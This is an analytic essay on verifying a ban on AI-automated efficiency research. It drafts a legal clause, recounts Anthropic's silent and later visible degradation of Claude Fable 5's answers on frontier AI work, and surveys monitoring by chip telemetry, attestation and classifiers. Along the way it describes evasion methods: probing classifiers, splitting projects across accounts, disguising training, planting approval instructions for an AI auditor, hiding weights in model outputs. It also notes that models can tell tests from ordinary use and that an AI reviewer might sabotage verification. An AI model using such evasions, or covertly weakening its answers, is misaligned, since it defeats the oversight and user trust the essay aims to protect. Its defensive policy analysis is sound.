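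In a post, starship006 argues that any boundary around the prohibited research would be too restrictive or too weak, that the danger of an accidental intelligence explosion is controversial, and that other measures would work better against malicious actors. As an alternative, starship006 suggests a less burdensome plan based on control evaluations, which test whether a developer could keep a model in check even if the model tried to cause harm.

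When a critic made the same complaint in reply to the plan's announcement, its drafters pointed to their definition of "found systems". A found system is an AI system found by mathematical optimisation, as when training finds a set of weights, rather than written by hand. They said the policy applies only to found systems, which are involved in a very small share of all AI activities, and leaves most harmless software alone. The critic answered that the definition still seems to include nearly all useful AI systems, such as ChatGPT, so the rule remains onerous.

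The "found system" definition excludes a lot of ordinary software, and inspectors could apply it easily, since they only have to check whether a program contains trained weights. But it cannot distinguish a major role in the research from a minor one, and nearly every case that matters for a compute cap involves a language model. It can also make a handwritten script that tries 10,000 combinations of training settings legal, while a language model that suggests ten might not be, even if the script saved more computation. The definition would be a good way to specify which tools companies must keep records of using, but it is a poor basis for deciding which research is illegal.

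### Could a measured quantity set the threshold?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated their research and what follows from it. The paper recommends using several together and does not offer any of them as a legal limit. Five could plausibly become one:

| Quantity | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on tests of AI research | No model above a set score may do AI research | Scores depend on the software around the model, and most tests cover only programming |
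| Computation for internal inference | A company must report when it passes a set number of FLOP | The same work needs fewer FLOP each year, and companies may classify jobs differently |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Inspectors visit any laboratory above a set percentage | Large training runs and chip prices also change the share |
| List of actions that AI systems may take without approval | No AI system may start a training run by itself | Written permissions may differ from practice |
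| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed score | The authority tightens the rules above a set rate | The fall appears afterwards and does not show who or what caused it |

The share of research spending that goes to computation is a poor measure of automation because it also depends on the price of computation. A legal limit on this share would mostly affect when companies buy computation. The share does rise when a laboratory replaces staff with agents, since the laboratory then spends more on chips and less on salaries. But if a laboratory spends $900 million on computation and $100 million on everything else, and the price of computation halves, the share falls from 90% to 82% even though agents do as much of the research as before.

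A cap's designer cares most about the yearly fall in training computation. The authority could use this figure to decide when to lower the cap, but a ban would make it awkward to measure. According to the paper, accurate estimates could require training extra models that companies would never deploy. Training models for these comparisons is itself an efficiency experiment, so the authority would have to run the experiments or license them.

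Nearly all of the metrics have two further problems. Companies collect most of the data themselves and could understate their automation if they feared government intervention. The metrics may also change little at the most dangerous moment. A laboratory might automate almost every task while progress still depends on people choosing the research direction. If an AI system then learned to do that task too, research could speed up dramatically.

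Two of the listed metrics could support a definition of the offence, though none is a good definition by itself. Internal inference could trigger a confidential report, since companies already track their computation closely and the paper recommends this kind of reporting. The list of permitted actions could become a condition of a licence. A cluster's records can show whether a person or an agent started a training run, which is much easier to establish than whether the agent's role was "major". This condition would not slow research much if the supervisor approved everything, but it would establish who was responsible.

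### A first draft and eight test cases

The clause below is the author's illustration and does not come from any treaty or law. It applies to both people and AI systems and defines prohibited research by its result.

> No one may carry out, or cause an AI system to carry out, research that is likely to improve general-purpose AI models or to reduce the computation needed to train or run them. This prohibition does not apply to research on specific applications or on AI safety.

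| Case | Result under the first draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion: programmers at an online shop and at an AI laboratory use the same tool | The tool's maker may be liable for the laboratory's research without knowing about it | Too strict |
| Automated hyperparameter search: a script tries 200 combinations of settings for a permitted training run | Probably illegal, because better settings make a better model | Too strict |
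| Faster chip code: an agent rewrites the code so that the same run takes half the time | Legal, because the number of operations stays the same | Right, unless the code helps people train on hidden computers |
| Synthetic training data: a model writes a million worked mathematics problems to train another model | Unclear, because producing data may not count as research | Too weak |
| Cheaper inference: an engineer halves the computation needed to run an existing chatbot | Illegal | Too strict for most models |
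| Interpretability work: an agent studies how a finished model does arithmetic and notices that part of the network is useless | Legal, and so is using the discovery to train models more cheaply | Too weak |
| Narrow medical model: an agent improves a model that reads chest X-rays | Legal | Right, but a general model sold to hospitals might also qualify |
| Overnight experiments: a researcher gives an agent a score to raise and goes home | Unclear, because any single experiment will probably fail | Too weak |

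The agent that runs experiments overnight is the most important case, because AI systems already do much of their efficiency research this way. A clause covering only work "likely" to improve efficiency could miss it, because if one experiment in a hundred succeeds, no single experiment was likely to improve anything. The clause should depend on what the work was meant to achieve, and an automated project leaves unusually good evidence of that in the program the agent needs to score its results. If that program gives a higher score to a language model that learns more from the same computation, the project is efficiency research, whatever the researcher calls it. The clause should also treat related experiments as one project. Two hundred experiments of 10^19 FLOP each total only 2 × 10^21, well below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, so no one would notice the project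 from its total computation alone.

A test based on a score for how much a model learns would also forbid hyperparameter search, in which a script looks for the training settings that give the best score. Every developer has to choose these settings, so the ban needs an exception, which the MIRI draft provides with its list of approved methods. A developer could search for the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, but could not use the search to design a new kind of layer.

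Synthetic data needs similar treatment. The clause has to mention data explicitly, since Epoch AI attributes much of recent progress to better data. Developers could legally use an approved recipe to produce data for a permitted run, but not look for a better recipe. The authority would have to approve recipes carefully, because some would amount to distillation from a stronger model.

Faster chip code can stay legal because it barely weakens a cap counted in FLOP, unless it makes it practical to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. Code of that kind might not save any computation, but it could help developers evade inspectors, so the revised clause prohibits it, using a category taken from Article VIII.

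Research on making inference more efficient is the hardest to classify. Companies that sell access to models have good reason to do it, and it makes useful services cheaper. But halving the compute needed to run a research-capable model also doubles the number of artificial researchers that fit on a hidden cluster. The book's version of Article VIII restricts all such work, while the list in the later version leaves it out. Requiring a licence only for work on research-capable models, and keeping the results confidential, seems a reasonable compromise.

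Most interpretability work does not need an exemption, because studying a finished model is not an attempt to train a better one. If a safety project has to compare training methods, the authority could license it by name (see the discussion of safety research). Researchers may also make relevant discoveries by accident, such as finding that part of a network is useless. Scher and colleagues want each country to set up a secure way to report these discoveries, and the clause can require researchers to do so.

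The medical exemption should depend on what the model can do, not on who buys it. The definition of a general-purpose model must also include the small models that researchers use as stand-ins for large ones. Many improvements to frontier models begin in small experiments, but a phrase like "frontier LLM development", which Anthropic used for its limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, could be read to exclude such experiments.

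The maker of a code completion tool should be responsible only for what it knows. The programmer at the laboratory is responsible for the project with or without the tool.

### The revised clause

> 1. No one may carry out work intended to increase the ability that a general-purpose model gains from a given amount of training computation, whether through its design, its training method or its data.
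> 2. No one may carry out work intended to make it practical to train a general-purpose model on computers that the verification authority cannot monitor.
> 3. People carry out work if they do it themselves, direct an AI system to do it, or knowingly allow it on a model or computers they control. The AI system's share of the work does not matter.
> 4. Instructions, scoring programs and comparisons between experiments count as evidence of intent and outweigh a stated purpose. Related experiments count as one project.
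> 5. Anyone may use methods on the approved list to choose settings and produce data for a permitted training run.
> 6. The authority may license named safety projects that paragraph 1 would otherwise forbid. Work to reduce the computation needed to run a research-capable model also requires a licence.
> 7. Anyone who accidentally discovers an improvement of the kind described in paragraph 1 or 2 must report it to the authority in confidence and may not use or publish it.
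> 8. A general-purpose model is one that can do many unrelated kinds of task, or a smaller model that stands in for one in an experiment.

The revised clause gives an acceptable answer in all eight cases, but small changes to the cases can still cause problems. An X-ray model is clearly narrow, but a model that reads doctors' notes is a language model, and a training method that works on those notes will probably work on other text. A violator could do efficiency research on medical language and claim that the model is not a stand-in for anything. Inspectors might notice that the agent also tests its methods on general text, or that the methods later appear in a general-purpose model. Otherwise, they would have to rely on expert judgement, which would sometimes be wrong.

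The clause also doesn't cover the software around a model, although better software can make a frozen model a better researcher. A ban on improving this software would be far too broad, because it would affect every business that builds its own agents. But without a ban, a violator could legally prepare a very good research agent and would break the law only when they switched it on. A drafter could close part of this gap by extending paragraph 1 to agent software developed by scoring it on AI research tasks. An inspector could recognise such a project from its scoring program, as with the overnight experiments.

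## Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop customers from using its newest model for some of the work that the revised clause would prohibit. There was no compute cap, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. But it had to define the work, detect it, and decide how to handle flagged requests, as anyone restricting AI-performed research would have to do.

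Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that screen requests. The launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of these flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction, on AI development, only in the 319-page system card.

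### The original rule

In the first version of section 1.5, Anthropic announced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were building pretraining pipelines (which prepare the data and run the training), building distributed training infrastructure (which spreads a run over many chips), and designing machine-learning accelerators (the chips themselves). Anthropic has since rewritten the section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original.

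Anthropic said it limited Claude Fable 5 because the model might speed up AI development in general, although it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

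Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures do not show how many of the flagged requests would be frontier development, or how much frontier development the safeguards would miss.

The most controversial part was the treatment of flagged requests. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would lower the quality of the answers, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and would not tell the user. An engineer debugging a distributed training program might therefore get a plausible but deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing.

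### Why Anthropic kept it silent

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

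There is a sound technical argument for making the safeguards silent. Many automated attacks on classifiers send a request in hundreds of versions and use each refusal to improve the next attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions a method of this kind, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that defeated earlier Anthropic classifiers. A slightly worse answer gives an attacker much less information than a refusal does. The post also asks why, if silence is so effective, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

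Readers of the post disagreed about whether weakening answers without telling users would fool a serious opponent. One expected Chinese developers to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours, so that only ordinary users would be fooled. Another replied that this might be hard for someone who had never seen the model's full-strength work. The difficulty probably depends on the task. A laboratory can time chip code and compare it with other models' code, but it would struggle to tell whether advice on designing a training run was the best Fable 5 could give.

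### The objections

Complaints began within hours of the release, and on 10 June *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He could accept the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity, but asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too.

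Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports a further concern among some researchers, that it would become harder to evaluate models or trust the results. The Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor told the newspaper that the safeguard had met with "uniform disdain". If Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI research, an outside tester could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the safeguard had interfered. If the authority verifying a compute cap relied on such tests to identify research-capable models, it would have to insist on testing them without hidden limits.

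Silent limits also make mistakes harder to correct. Users who see a wrongful refusal can report it, and according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. Users cannot report errors from a silent limit, and the company could widen the rule without anyone noticing. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, complained that filters were already affecting its work on running models efficiently. If the complaint came before the change, SemiAnalysis may have run into a different classifier, since users could not see this one.

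Several critics thought the real motive was competition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He said that concentrating these capabilities would slow scientific progress, and suggested that the model would refuse to help with AI for cancer research. The published rule was narrower than he suggested, although Fable 5's separate biology classifier did block a lot of medical work.

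### The case for Anthropic

A ban in the terms of service does little to stop a developer who is willing to break it. Claude was officially unavailable in China, but users there routinely found ways to reach it. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use the model to accelerate development of their own models. This was a prediction from the week of the release rather than a test result, but it suggests that a technical limit may stop people whom a contract would not.

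Anthropic also disclosed the policy itself in the model's documentation. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reports that the restriction was missing there, though leaving it out of the announcement made it easy to overlook. If Anthropic was right that its models could speed up less careful developers, declining to sell them that help was a fairly modest precaution. Most of the criticism was about secrecy, which Anthropic could fix without giving up the restriction.

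### The change to a visible limit

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, 10 June, about a day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Starting that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. Developers who connect to the model directly would instead get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

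Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, the company explains that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. It also says that the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier LLM development, but no longer gives the 0.03% estimate.

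One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was still good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

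Falling back to Opus 4.8 is also a weak restriction, because that model did all the engineering without human help in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. A blocked user therefore lost only the difference in capability between two strong models. That may be enough for a company that wants to keep its lead, but a compute cap would require either a fallback model that cannot do the prohibited research or an outright refusal.

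### Which models the limit covers now

The restriction was still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists "frontier_llm" as a category of refused requests. Someone who read only the system cards might miss this, because the introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, discusses the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but has no equivalent of the old section 1.5.

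| Model | Limit on frontier AI development |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, at release | Weaker answers, with no notice |
| Fable 5 since the change, and Fable 5.1 | Visible switch to an Opus model |
| Mythos 5 | None of Fable 5's classifiers, but only selected partners have access |
| Opus 5 | None |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible switch to Opus 5 |

Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's ability. That would explain why it exempts Opus 5, whose *System Card* (2026) describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. But the exemption also lets a customer blocked on Fable 5 continue the same work on Opus 5.

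The examples have changed too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists distributed training infrastructure and accelerator design, but has replaced pretraining pipelines with writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Fable 5 may still not help with pretraining pipelines, since these are only examples. Anthropic gives no reason for adding kernels, but it may want to avoid helping developers who cannot easily buy Nvidia chips, given how quickly Mythos reportedly got Claude running on chips that were new to Anthropic.

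Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category even when the model has produced no output, which it says will disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It justifies the charge by saying that the category has a low rate of false positives, but it publishes no figure, and according to the developers' guide, harmless machine-learning work can trigger a refusal. Biologists and security researchers can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions, but the help pages mention no such programme for AI researchers, including those who work on safety.

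### What a drafter can learn about definitions

The developers' guide defines the category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models". The contents list of the Fable 5 system card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". A test based on competition makes sense in a contract between a company and its customers, but it is the wrong test for a compute cap, because a better training method weakens the cap no matter who finds it.

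The examples are also a poor match for efficiency research. They mostly concern the engineering of very large training runs, which a cap would already prohibit. A programmer who asks an agent to test data filters overnight on a small language model might not count as a frontier developer, though that project could do more to weaken a cap. Kernels for unusual chips, by contrast, would help a covert project but save very few FLOP.

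The wording of the limit was also unclear. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author asked could work out whether their projects would trigger the limit, and that they hesitated to use Fable 5 as a result. Work on safer training methods and on how models function internally is close to ordinary model development. Visible refusals help because researchers can at least find the boundary by trying. A law would need to go further, by providing published examples and someone researchers could ask in advance.

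### What a drafter can learn about detection

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. This would help enforce the revised clause, because an agent's scoring program is likely to be among the files. But it can cause mistakes when a user is only reading about restricted work. Anthropic is also starting to consider how much it trusts an account, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

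A determined user could still divide a project into requests that each look like normal programming, or spread it over several accounts. A classifier would have to link these requests to detect the project, much as the revised clause treats related experiments as one project.

It is unclear how well the limit resists such attempts. The Fable 5 system card describes attacks by outside testers on the cybersecurity classifiers, but its table of contents lists no similar test for AI development. Error rates at this scale are a separate problem for anyone monitoring a large laboratory.

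### How it differs from an agreement

Anthropic set this rule alone and changed it in about a day. That speed let the company correct a mistake, but a government that had accepted limits in return for the rule would want to know that nobody could loosen it as easily. The rule also bound only Anthropic's customers, who could take the same request to another company or download an open-weight model.

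Anthropic continued to use its own models this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers, and the system card describes Anthropic staff using it, in one case to investigate a new way of steering models. Anthropic can defend the difference by arguing that its safeguards are better than other developers', but no outside body had to agree before it applied the rule.

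The company also judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers. This means it restricted its customers before the model reached the level at which, under its own policy, automated research counts as a serious risk. An agreement could reasonably impose restrictions that early, but they would have to cover the developer as well as its customers.

Outsiders could not verify any of this. A notice shows that a limit applied to one request, but its absence does not prove that the model gave its best answer. To satisfy a rival government, Anthropic would have had to show which classifiers were running, that they covered every copy of the model, and that its own staff could not switch them off.

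## Checking declared computers and laboratories

A verification authority would need evidence of compliance from every company and government laboratory with a research-capable model. It would start with declared sites, whose owners have told inspectors where their chips are and what they use them for. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a restriction on AI research. Twelve apply to declared organisations and five to the use of declared chips, and seven of those 17 matter most when AI systems do the research. An authority would probably begin with the mechanisms that need only people and paperwork, and add the technical ones when they are ready.

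| Mechanism | Who observes what | Warning sign | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | The authority reads plans before work starts | Agents work on a project that nobody registered | Could start at once |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors based in the laboratory watch its daily work | Staff cannot explain what a group of agents is doing | Could start once the authority has trained enough people |
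| Review of code and experiment logs | An AI reviewer reads them and reports suspicious findings | A scoring program rewards learning more from the same computation | Tools exist, but mostly look for bugs and security flaws |
| Review of large training runs | Inspectors or an AI reviewer compare the code with known methods | The run uses an unfamiliar method | Feasible for code, but not yet for data |
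| Monitoring of chip activity | Sensors record power use and similar signals | A cluster declared for inference is training a model | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| List of approved models | Inspectors test which model is running | The output does not match the approved model | Prototypes |
| Classifiers on inference | A program reads requests, answers and tool use | An agent is looking for cheaper ways to train models | Companies use them, but cannot prove full coverage to outsiders |

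### Plans, records and resident auditors

A registered plan for an automated project would name the research question, the models, the largest experiment and the program that scores the results. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It also makes deliberate violations harder to excuse, because a laboratory caught doing restricted research either had its plan approved by mistake or avoided registering it. Registration does not show that the AI agents follow the plan. Their instructions can change quickly, so the authority would have to require a new registration whenever the scoring program changes.

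Inspectors could compare the plans with records that the laboratory has to keep, such as code changes, meeting notes and logs of what the chips ran. Scher also suggests having five or more employees in different divisions regularly state that no restricted research is under way. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify company accounts personally, with criminal penalties for lying. Such statements take little effort but would do little against a highly competent violator.

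The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Resident auditors at an AI laboratory could question staff, ask to see any project and check that nobody has switched off the monitoring software. But the auditors could read only a tiny fraction of the work done by tens of thousands of agents running at once. They would be most useful for supervising the automated checks and getting to know employees who might report a violation. They would also see many trade secrets, which makes foreign auditors much harder to accept than domestic ones.

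### Automated review of code and training runs

Scher proposes that an AI system review all the code, logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. The system could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the program to a human inspector.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a way for an AI to audit private code. The auditor runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's operator cannot look into, and gives only yes-or-no answers. Its main weakness is that the laboratory can plant instructions in the code, such as a comment telling the auditor to approve everything. These instructions would remain in a signed transcript, so a later check could find them. Scher adds that the reviewing system might not be good enough at the task, or might try to sabotage verification. Inspectors would also have to make sure that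 the laboratory submits all its code, because a reviewer cannot tell from the code it receives whether any is missing.

Reviewing large training runs can reveal research done elsewhere. Someone who finds a better method on a small hidden cluster will want to use it on a large one, and inspectors probably know about most large clusters. If the code for a declared run contains a method that was neither public nor registered, inspectors can ask where it came from. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it keeps the results of covert research off the biggest computers. The review can't detect methods that violators develop and use entirely on hidden chips.

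Improvements to training data are harder to recognise than improvements to code, which leaves a serious gap in enforcement. A reviewer would first have to confirm that the laboratory used the data it submitted, and Scher says the methods for this need more research. The reviewer would then have to distinguish an approved data recipe from a better one, perhaps by limiting the amount of AI-generated text or the models allowed to produce it.

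The authority could also test finished models for abilities that the declared computation and methods do not explain. An unexpected gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can accurately predict what abilities a training run will produce. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes the results less reliable.

### Telling training from inference

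Most experiments in efficiency research are small training runs, and training leaves physical traces. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that an operator can spread the energy used for this extra computation over time but cannot avoid using it. They trained a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use.

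The readings come from inside the chip, where the operator's software might falsify them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a current sensor clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of sensor, without any examples of forbidden work. Its method records the chip doing permitted work and flags anything that looks different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single power meter for a whole data centre, which would be much easier to install.

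| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% of classifications correct; 3.06% of other work mistaken for training | 43–87% detected for the hardest unseen disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds, one H200 | 97% correctly sorted into training, inference or non-AI work | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
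| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one H200, one small model | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% flagged for five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre, five-minute windows | At least 96% of training runs detected with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of windows detected for the hardest disguise, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

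Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier most thoroughly against evasion. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. When they left each family out of the training in turn and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 92.2%. The hardest cases came from evaders who knew how the classifier worked.

The classifier detected disguised training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, so most of the failures involved single chips. This is reassuring for a rule about large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but less so for a rule about efficiency research, where one chip may be enough for a useful experiment.

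All of these results depend on conditions that may not hold in a real data centre. If the operator owns the chips, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs hardware that prevents anyone from falsifying the readings. An outside sensor avoids that problem but needs physical access to the chips and probably inspectors on site. Kimpson's system may also miss training, without showing any sign of failure, if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work. Inspectors can test the system by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

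False alarms also add up across a large site. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a data centre of 100,000 raised alarms that often, inspectors would face about 270,000 a day. A meter for the whole building would produce far fewer, though Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm also triggers their detector. The detector's main advantage may be the extra computation needed to evade it. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise required 93–267% more to train an equally good model.

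Inspectors cannot tell from chip activity whether a training run is of a restricted kind, because an engineer adapting an approved model to a hospital's records and an agent testing a new data filter may use the chips in much the same way. Chip activity also doesn't reveal the research that agents do through inference. The authority could make monitoring chip activity more useful by allowing only inference on most clusters. Any training there would then be a violation, and inspectors could limit code review to the few clusters where training is allowed.

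### Identifying the model that is running

If the authority could be sure that chips ran only approved models, and that none of those models could do restricted research, it would not have to read users' prompts. Scher notes that the closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

A secure enclave can sign a statement about which model it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes including fingerprints of the model's weights and code, so that a user can confirm that an answer came from a model auditors have tested. An inspector could use the same statement to check that the model is on the approved list, if they trust the enclave.

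Inspectors can also ask for a model's output and try to reproduce it. An exact match is rarely possible, because chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the most likely word. Models normally choose partly at random, which adds more variation.

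Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this variation by agreeing on the random numbers in advance. The inspector runs the declared model on the same request with the same random numbers and compares its output with the operator's, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). If the operator used the declared model, more than 98% of tokens match. A model with less precisely stored weights produces more mismatches, and 300 tokens were enough to tell it from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes can be harder to detect when the operator and the inspector use different types of chip.

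This test adds almost no work for the operator, and the inspector can check a finished answer several times faster than the model wrote it. But the inspector needs a computer with both the weights and the users' requests, the two things a company most wants to protect. The test also doesn't show whether the request was legal, so an agent that uses an approved coding model to improve a training method would pass.

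The same comparison makes it harder to smuggle weights out of a declared site by hiding them in a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested it on models of 3 to 30 billion weights in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. For the largest model, they estimate that an attacker could send less than 0.5% of the hidden information they could send without the check. At a site with heavy traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one day. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

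### Reading requests, and the problem of false alarms

As long as approved models can do restricted research, someone or something has to monitor how people use them. Scher proposes running classifiers on all inference at monitored sites, covering users' requests, the models' answers and any tool use. Companies already do this for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research would be a fairly small step. But people can disguise their requests, and even a good classifier raises many false alarms when restricted research is rare.

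Suppose that people send 100 million requests a day to declared models and that 0.03% of them, or 30,000, are restricted. (The 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate for its original limit on Claude Fable 5.) Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of the restricted requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

It then catches 28,500 restricted requests and misses 1,500. But it also flags about 500,000 of the 99.97 million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 is right. If restricted requests were a tenth as common, one flag in 176 would be right.

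A second stage of review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more capable AI reviewer reads every flagged request and the surrounding conversation, and that it confirms 90% of the restricted requests and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. If both stages tend to make the same mistakes, the reviewer might wrongly confirm 20% of the harmless ones instead.

| Review | Restricted requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
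|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 28,500 | 500,000 | 5% |
| With a good second stage | 25,650 | 10,000 | 72% |
| With a second stage that repeats many of the mistakes | 25,650 | 100,000 | 20% |

Even in the better case, the system now misses 4,350 restricted requests a day instead of 1,500. Checking the remaining 35,650 flags at five minutes each would take about 370 human reviewers working eight-hour days. The automated reviewer would still have to read half a million harmless conversations every day.

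Grouping the requests by project would help more than a better classifier. An agent that sends 1,000 restricted requests in a day would set off about 950 flags, while an ordinary account with 1,000 requests would set off about five. The authority could ignore any account with fewer than 100 flags and still find the project. These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly, but a university course on machine learning or a licensed safety laboratory might set off hundreds, so reviewers would need to know about such users in advance. A violator could also divide a project among many accounts.

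### Proving to a rival government that every request was checked

Suppose an American company runs an agreed classifier on every request, and the Chinese government wants proof. The company will not let Chinese inspectors read its customers' requests or copy its weights, and the inspectors will not believe a report from software that the company controls. They need to know that the record of requests is complete, that it matches what the chips did, and that the agreed classifier checked every request.

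*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to secure the record. A device on every cable in or out of the data centre computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which do not reveal the text. They later choose some of the hashes at random, and the company must send the matching originals to a secure facility that both sides accept. That facility can run the classifier and report the result without showing anyone the text. The device splits the light in optical cables so that each side can see what the other receives, and neither has to trust the other's processors.

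If the company has misreported 0.1% of its records, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This works well against large-scale cheating, but a research project can involve far fewer false records. If the company falsified the records of only 1,000 requests out of 100 million, the inspectors' chance of finding one would fall to about 3%. They would need around 320,000 checks to raise it to 96% again.

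The device is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would record only what enters or leaves the data centre, so an agent could do weeks of research inside and send out a few lines describing a better data filter, which might look like any other answer.

To find such work, inspectors must account for what the chips do between messages. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest repeating some of the declared work on trusted chips to estimate what all of it should require, then comparing that estimate with physical measurements such as power use. If the chips use more power than the declared requests should need, they may be doing undeclared work. The estimate would have to be very precise to rule out efficiency research. At a site with 100,000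 chips, an error of 0.1% would leave the equivalent of 100 chips unaccounted for, about six times the number that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities.

Secure enclaves could show that the classifier ran. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), an enclave signs a statement that a particular monitoring model gave a particular verdict on a particular output. That model checks for leaks of private information, but an enclave could sign the same kind of statement for one that checks for restricted research. Inspectors could then compare the number of signed verdicts with the record of requests.

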